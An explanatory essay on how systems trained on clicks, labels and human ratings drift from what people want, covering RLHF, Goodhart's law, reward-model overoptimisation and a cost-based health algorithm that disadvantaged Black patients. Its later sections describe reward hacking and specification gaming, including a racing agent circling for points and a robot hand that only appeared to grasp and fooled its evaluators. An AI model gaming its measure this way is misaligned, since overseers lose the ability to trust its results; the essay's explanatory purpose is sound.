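# How machine learning systems trained on human data cause harm without understanding what they do

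## How a machine learns what to aim for from human data

Many computer systems now learn what to do from records of human behaviour. A social media feed, for example, uses a log of what the user clicked, skipped or watched to choose the next post, and it can do this without any concept of a person. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that each person is "simply a click history" to such an algorithm.

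A feed like this can harm its users even though nobody chose the harm. The engineers may have wanted users to enjoy themselves, and the program may contain nothing that represents enjoyment or harm. We need to understand how the system came to aim at anything, through data and some fairly simple arithmetic, before we can explain how the harm comes about or whether it matters that the system does not know what it is doing.

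### Models, training and reward

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a sound recording into a word, or a user's history and a post into the probability that the user will click on the post. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large system has billions of them. Training gradually adjusts these numbers so that the outputs score better on some measure. Engineers write the measure and the adjustment procedure, but nobody sets the parameters by hand.

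Russell explains this with speech recognition. Engineers supply many recordings of words such as "cat" and "cut", each labeled with the right answer, and a training program tunes the model's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. No programmer writes a rule for telling the two words apart. To tune the parameters, the program uses a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 when the recording contains "cat", the loss is 0.51. Once tuning has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

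Some tasks have no single right answer, only outcomes that are better or worse. For these tasks, designers use a reward, a number that training makes as large as possible. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats loss and reward as roughly the same idea with the sign reversed. A system's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose its next output or action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that collects more reward.

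Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates all this with a thermostat. It observes the temperature of a room and can turn a heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training strengthens the choices that led to reward, until the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. In symbols, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

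r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The thermostat's reward has no term for the fuel bill, or for whether anyone is at home.

### Four kinds of human data

A label is the right answer to a question about an example, supplied by a person. For example, a person might label a recording as containing the word "cat", or a square of a picture as containing a traffic light. Training on labels makes a model imitate the people who did the labelling, and it imitates them best where there are many examples. Facial recognition is less accurate for some groups of people. The labels are usually correct, and Russell attributes the lower accuracy mostly to how few examples of those groups the data contain.

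A demonstration records a person doing the task, such as driving a car or doing a household chore in front of a robot. The system learns to do what the person would have done in the same situation. The designers therefore don't have to define good driving, though Rudner and Toner point out that the method is limited to what people can demonstrate. Ordinary text also works as a demonstration, on a vast scale, because every sentence on a web page records which word somebody put next.

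A platform's behaviour log, by contrast, records the clicks, scrolling and viewing time of people who were not trying to teach anything. Arvind Narayanan explains why platforms rely on such records in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want contented users who keep coming back, but it has no good way to measure how much showing them a particular post contributes to that. Engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, gives it feedback on every post. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects the user to watch, and before 2012 it ranked them by the likelihood of a click.

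X (2026), in the public description of its "For You" feed, lists fifteen actions whose probability a model predicts for each candidate post, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals first:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X's ranking formula gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes the same kind of sum from when the platform was called Twitter. X also uses the list of accounts a user follows and runs separate classifiers for spam and for types of post, so describing its data as "click history" is a simplification. Still, the ranking model learns what counts as relevant from past engagement.

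X's model only predicts, and the maximising happens when the feed sorts posts by score. Russell instead describes a policy that maximises the long-run click rate, and his argument that feeds learn to change their users depends on the feed using such a policy.

Judgements are verdicts that people give on a system's output, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. They suit tasks that people cannot easily define or perform but can recognise when done well. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people watched pairs of clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these choices. Training on judgements pushes a system towards whatever its judges approve of. The judges can be a product's users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update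 to GPT-4o that included a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days.

### Training a chat model

In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives passages of text, much of it from the web, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss, a measure of the model's error, falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

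Fine-tuning on example answers changes that. People write good replies to sample requests, and training continues on those replies with the same next-token loss. The model then answers that the capital is Paris. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using a method it later applied to ChatGPT with slight changes. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs, and the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

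An example answer gives the model something to copy but no measure of better and worse. So the contractors next ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. This is a second model, usually a modified copy of the first, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how people would rate the answer. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula from Bradley and Terry's work of 1952. If answers A and B get the rewards r(A) and r(B), then

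P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Suppose A gets 2 and B gets 1. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the person did choose A, the loss is the negative logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the parameters harder to bring B's reward up relative to A's. Only the difference counts. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so the number on its own carries no information about whether an answer is any good.

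*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), the main source of the method, treats the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". "Explaining" here means only that this hidden quantity, put into the formula, predicts the human's choices. The paper also allows for raters who make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the better option is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the learned function a surrogate for the true reward and notes a tacit assumption that the best policy under the surrogate is also the best under the true reward. The method depends heavily on this assumption, but fitting the reward model does not check it.

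The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chat model, now called the policy, writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Designers usually reduce the score by a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. Training a model by reinforcement, with a reward derived from human ratings or comparisons, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

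Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors did. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had been fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

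Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 that go through many rounds of training, often using example answers written by other models. Training also now includes a large share of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct, so no human judgment enters the reward at that point. Human approval remains one signal among several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the answers.

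### Proxies, new situations and people's reasons

The designers of these systems cannot put what they want directly into a formula. The intended objective is what they or the users want the system to bring about, and a proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. In Rudner and Toner's example, someone who wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything may have to settle for a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. Clicks are a proxy for satisfaction, and contractors' choices are a proxy for helpfulness. Next-word prediction is also a proxy, and a surprisingly good one, for giving a sensible response to any prompt.

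Training also covers a limited range of situations, and the system is then used in others. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings may be used on a crackly phone line, or a chat model trained mostly on English requests may get one in another language. A good score on the training situations doesn't guarantee good results in new ones, although often nothing goes wrong. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data, and Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that it had generalised the idea of following instructions.

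The training procedure includes no record of why people clicked or rated as they did. The loss compares a prediction with a recorded entry, which holds only the fact that the user clicked or that the contractor chose A. A click made out of interest leaves the same entry as one made out of disgust or by accident, and in otherwise identical circumstances, each changes the parameters in the same way.

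A system can predict which films people will enjoy using only past ratings. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for a better way of predicting them. According to Narayanan, the technique that came to dominate the contest uses only a table of the scores people gave films, and finds a set of hidden attributes that roughly reproduces the table. With enough data it recovers genres, though it labels them with arbitrary codes instead of names like "comedy". It predicts who will enjoy a film they have never seen without any information about what makes a comedy funny.

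A system trained on human data may still represent people's reasons. Training can favour parameters that encode them if doing so improves the predictions, and a chat model is first trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves. But training would produce this representation because it lowered the loss or raised the reward, and would not push it to be more accurate than that required.

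## Why a learned proxy comes apart from what people want

Training raises a system's score on a proxy, but people care about the intended objective. For any one output, the gap is the difference between its score and how good it is. Every proxy has some gap, and often it does little damage. The gap matters more once a system selects for high scores, because the system then favours outputs that the proxy overrates as well as good ones.

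The amount of damage depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard training or selection pushes a system towards high scores. Picking the better of two draft answers applies very little pressure, while picking the best of 60,000 or running reinforcement learning for a long time applies a lot.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known, shorter version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms to explain why this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them.

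In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so selecting for high proxy scores also selects for errors in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best, and a coach who expects the best will be disappointed. The coach still does better than by choosing at random. Discounting extreme scores in advance corrects for much of the disappointment, and *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat.

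Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Someone who waters houseplants once or twice a week may notice that the plants getting more water grow faster. Watering them five times a day will kill them, but the earlier observations couldn't show this because they covered only one or two waterings a week.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy may not advance the goal. For example, children in homes full of books may do well at school mostly because parents who buy books also help with homework. If so, a council that delivers books to every home may not improve children's marks.

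In adversarial Goodhart, other people learn how the measure works and exploit it for their own aims. Once restaurants know that diners choose by star rating, some will buy fake reviews. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mild version of this with online documents. One language model ranked the documents, a second rewrote some of the losers to resemble the winners while keeping the facts intact, as instructed, and a third judged quality. After 20 rounds, the correlation between resembling a winner and quality had fallen in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.068 from already low starting values. It fell less when the rewriting aimed at randomly chosen features. The correlation fell even though the documents did not generally get worse.

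### A health programme that predicted cost in place of need

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, the team could see the algorithm's inputs, predictions and training objective, as well as what later happened to the patients.

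The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, and produces a risk score for the following year. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors had to consider anyone above the 55th. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the label in the training data was the patient's total medical spending.

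The researchers compared the health of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with the same risk scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

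The algorithm was good at predicting cost, which was its label. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so a check of its accuracy on costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance doesn't explain the gap, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Even a perfect predictor of cost would have given Black patients lower scores, on average, than White patients with the same number of conditions.

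The failure resembles regressional Goodhart, since cost and need are imperfectly correlated. But the errors for one group all ran in the same direction, so a larger dataset or a better model would not have averaged them out. Ordinary prediction of cost instead of need was also enough to cause the harm, without hard optimisation. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly attributes the failure to the mismatch between target and proxy rather than to conventional model bias. It adds that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a measure of need.

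The designers had clear reasons to choose cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that it summarises health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Saving money was also one of the programme's aims. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way, each with a different label. The first columns below show the share of all spending and of all active chronic conditions accounted for by the patients each predictor rated as highest risk.

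| Label the predictor learned | Share of total costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels look defensible, and the predictions were highly correlated, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the original bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

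The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing anything else about the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the product was Impact Pro, sold by a division of UnitedHealth Group. On the day the study appeared in *Science*, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company, calling on it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth correctly replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", but the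 researchers were objecting to that design.

The case has since become a standard test for methods that find bad labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to health-care claims with the same choice of labels. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the label that produced the least bias.

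### Optimising too hard against a reward model

The cost predictor failed without much optimisation pressure. To find out what more pressure does to a proxy, researchers have to measure the true objective repeatedly while a system optimises, and human raters are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a chat model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

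They did this with best-of-n sampling, which has the model write n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

To track how far each method had moved the model's behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of the probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the starting one. The KL divergence is the average of this over the new policy's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the researchers used a formula that depends only on the number of samples:

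KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the improvement in gold score over the starting model, the results fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The number a determines the early gain, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them than it seems. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They concede that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

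Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The best-of-n curve is then R = d − 0.25d², and the KL formula gives the number of samples at each point.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | True score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

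Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from six samples gives three-quarters of the largest possible gain in true score, which comes at about 150 samples. With more samples, the chosen answers get worse even though their proxy scores keep rising, and at 24 million samples they are no better than a single answer taken without selection. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same harm, so the researchers warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

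Gao and colleagues connect the shape of the curve to Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then the expected true gain is the proxy's gain (after subtracting any average error) multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the proxy's gain is real. This fraction is never negative, so regressional Goodhart of this kind can shrink the gain but can't make true quality fall. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

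Optimising against larger proxy models, or ones trained on more data, gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger chat model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers tried only two sizes. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and at any given KL divergence the score was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

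The curves leave out adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the reward model on purpose, because the researchers considered their GPT-3 family models too weak to do that. The curves also describe only the distance between a proxy and the gold model. Human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and the experiment can't capture that.

### Evidence from larger models and human ratings

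More recent work has asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory puts the achievable gain at roughly

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the ceiling. Once K passes log M, extra optimisation can add little, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly, because of the logarithm and the square root. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling in this simple form by about 40%.

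In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the best gold scores rose in line with the square root of log M, which explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. Plain log M fitted about equally well when the labels were noisy and the proxy was small. The judge was again a model, and they leave testing with human preferences to future work.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They worked with existing collections in which several people had rated the same texts, such as summaries and translations. One rater's scores served as the proxy, and the average of the others served as the truth. In a further test, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. The researchers gradually gave more weight to the texts with high proxy scores and calculated what happened to the human average. For a small KL divergence K,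 they derive a gain of about

A√K + BK

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve above, since d is √K. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the texts predicted the gain on the other 70% more accurately than three simpler rules did, including one that left out B.

However, Choi and colleagues checked this only up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Taking the better of two answers already gives 0.19 by the best-of-n formula. Their results therefore support the gentle early part of the curve but do not cover the part where true quality falls. They also mostly reweighted existing texts instead of training a model. In their one training experiment, the gain was about half of what reweighting gave at the same KL, and a reward model did the scoring.

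Most of the evidence for the full rise and fall therefore still comes from models used in place of people. Gao and colleagues report that people had often seen the effect in practice before 2022, but that nobody had measured it carefully because human labels were so expensive. The general shape seems more reliable than any particular peak.

### Three mathematical results

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models a world with limited resources and several features that people value, and a proxy that counts only some of those features. Under certain conditions, optimising such a proxy indefinitely makes people's total utility arbitrarily low.

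Suppose a city divides 10 units of money between roads and parks, and residents' utility is log(roads) + log(parks), but the proxy counts only roads. If the city starts with 2 units for roads and 8 for parks, utility is 2.8. Shifting money to roads raises utility to 3.2 at an even split, but utility then falls to 2.2 when roads get 9 units and to −2.3 when they get 9.99. As the parks budget approaches zero, utility falls without limit while the proxy keeps rising.

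The result depends on the features competing for resources and on nothing limiting the damage. A law protecting a minimum budget for parks, for example, would limit the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by updating the proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues note that the toy environments in this work produced curves very similar to their own.

Joar Skalse and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a proxy as "unhackable", or completely safe to optimise, if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. This condition is very demanding. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of the result, if a system can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a nontrivial proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

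Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing, so a gain on one task can hide a loss on another. Suppose people want a robot to clean the kitchen and the bathroom, but its proxy counts only the kitchen. A policy that cleans the kitchen slightly more often and the bathroom much less often scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Some trade like this exists unless the two rewards order all policies identically. If the system has only a limited set of policies to choose from, however, the set may not allow such a trade, and Skalse and colleagues prove that useful proxies without one, which they call unhackable, exist in such cases. The theorem also covers only whether a harmful change is possible, not how much harm it would do or how likely training is to find it, so even a proxy that could do almost no harm counts as hackable.

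*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether RLHF's KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting version, works depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. When errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and loosening the penalty keeps improving the true result if the errors are also independent of true quality. When errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are rare but not negligible, and some policies can earn unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model while giving answers no better than that model's.

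For example, suppose the probability of an error of x or more is 1/x². Then one in a million of the starting model's answers has an error of at least 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises average reward by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.08. One answer in a trillion has an error of at least a million. Giving those answers 0.1% of the time raises average reward by at least 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If the errors were normally distributed, giving the one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time would raise average reward by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which would hardly justify the KL penalty.

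*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without reinforcement learning. It studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse results among the very highest scores. Kwa and colleagues tested some existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, so their theorem describes a danger for future reward signals more than a known fault in those models.

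### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

Many proxies work. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin, even though its reward model only roughly approximated their judgements. This is consistent with the theory, because the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Kwa and colleagues concern what happens in the limit of optimization, and most systems stop well short of that. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns only what is possible.

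One reason for this success is that the optimization pressure is weak. In the worked example above, any number of samples from 6 to 22,000 achieves at least three-quarters of the best available gain, so the number doesn't have to be chosen precisely. Such mild selection mostly picks among answers like those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable.

Stopping optimization in time also works, but someone has to know when to stop. The proxy score doesn't show when the true reward peaks, because it rises both before and after the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) measures the damage as the drop from the highest true reward at any level of optimization pressure to the true reward at full pressure, which is also the amount a perfectly timed stop would preserve. Outside a simulation, finding the right time to stop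 requires an independent check on the real objective, such as a new round of human ratings.

Developers can also use fresh ratings to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final true score. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which they did not test, and the formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Training new reward models would also not reduce regressional Goodhart.

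Accuracy also helps, provided the model predicts the right thing. Impact Pro predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, but optimising less strongly or stopping earlier would not have made cost a fair measure of need. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer and the hospital should have checked what predicted cost measures, and for whom, before using it as a proxy. They could have linked claims to clinical records and compared risk scores with actual illness in each group.

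## Specification gaming: meeting the measure and missing the aim

The hospital software predicted cost well, but its makers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Other systems score well without doing the intended job at all. In one robotics experiment, engineers wanted an arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without placing the block on the blue one.

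*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to explain the term, which it defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the measure is a reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking. By then, the team at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples, building on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list that Victoria Krakovna started in 2018. The list also requires the behaviours to be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

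A system games its specification when it meets the stated objective but misses what the designers wanted, and does so through an exploit rather than poor work. A robot arm that drops the red block on the floor is not gaming its specification, because it earns no reward. Hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost is a borderline case. It met its objective and missed the aim, but predicting cost from insurance claims is a straightforward way to do a badly chosen task.

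Deciding what counts as an exploit takes judgement. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede there is no objective way to tell exploits from legitimate solutions. If the aim is only to find out whether a learning algorithm can raise a score, the flipped block counts as a success. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarks that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it. He proposes a firmer definition, under which reward hacking happens when a system pursues a proxy that suits a certain range of behaviour and, by doing so, does worse on the true objective outside that range.

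### Where the fault lies

Specification gaming requires a gap between the intended objective and the proxy. That gap can arise in a hand-written reward, a reward that a model learns from people, or the test or simulator that produces the score.

Engineers wrote the Lego reward by hand. To fix it, they would have had to add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to overlook until someone has seen the block flipped.

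Designers who use a learned reward don't have to list such conditions. But the people judging the results may misjudge what they see, or the reward model may generalise incorrectly from accurate judgements.

A learning system can exploit flaws in a simulator however good the reward is. For instance, a simulated robot that had to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond simulations, even though real physics has no bugs, because the underlying cause is a false assumption, often about a detail the designer never considered. The designer of a system to manage real traffic may assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough system might find one.

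### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a faulty hand-written reward. The company was training an agent, a system that chooses actions, to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent was racing.

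The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after being hit. It steered in a large circle, timing each lap to knock them over just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Without needing to finish, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as an example of reward shaping, which gives a system some reward on the way to a distant goal so that it has something to learn from early on. Shaping can change which policy is best, but one form of it is safe. The designer assigns a number Φ to every situation, such as the distance a boat has covered along the course, and the extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

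γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight on later rewards. Take γ = 1. A boat that moves from the 100-metre mark to the 110-metre mark earns 10 points, and it loses them again if it drifts back. Over any closed loop the gains and losses cancel, so going in circles earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners had no such balance, and every lap of the lagoon paid as much as the one before.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

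### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

Six months later the company and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which relied on human feedback throughout. It used the method behind the simulated backflip, training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of clips. Each clip lasts one or two seconds, and a choice usually takes three to five seconds. People keep comparing clips while the policy trains, so they keep seeing newer behaviour.

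OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot given the task of grasping an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. The robot only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators approved.

Selection can produce this behaviour in small steps, without any intent to deceive, although a person who did the same would be deceiving the evaluators, and OpenAI wrote of policies that trick them. On a flat screen, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. Suppose that, during its early random movements, the hand passes between the camera and the object. The evaluator prefers that clip to one in which the hand is plainly nowhere near the object. The reward model then predicts more reward for similar positions, and training makes them more common. Later pairs of clips both show a hand close to the line of sight, and the evaluator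 picks the more convincing one. After enough rounds, the hand settles in the position that looks most like a grasp.

OpenAI did not publish a record of these steps, so this is a reconstruction. But every step follows from the procedure, and none requires the policy to represent a camera, a viewer or a false belief. The evaluator's point of view affects the policy only through a predicted reward. Hovering in the right place is also probably easier to discover by chance than closing the fingers around something, so it would tend to appear first.

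The company fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth so that they could stop rewarding the wrong thing.

A different fault appeared in the video game Pong. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The simulated judge in this test always chose the clip that had earned more in the game, so the comparisons were correct and the fault was in the reward model trained on them. Collecting new comparisons during training helps with this problem, but it would have done little for the robot hand, because more choices made from the same misleading camera angle would have repeated the mistake.

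### Why an exploit needs no insight

Training reinforces whatever scores well, for whatever reason, and the robot hand is one example. Rudner and Toner mention a noughts-and-crosses program, produced by simulated evolution, that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Simulated evolution copies winning programs with random changes, so a program whose odd moves happened to crash its opponents would win and be copied, whether or not anything in it represented a crash.

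In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) writes that there is "no requirement that the optimizer explicitly understand the evaluator's defect". He compares three ways of improving a language model against a score: changing its weights (parameters), selecting the best of several outputs, and rewriting the standing instructions in its prompt. All three can exploit a faulty score, because each keeps what scores well.

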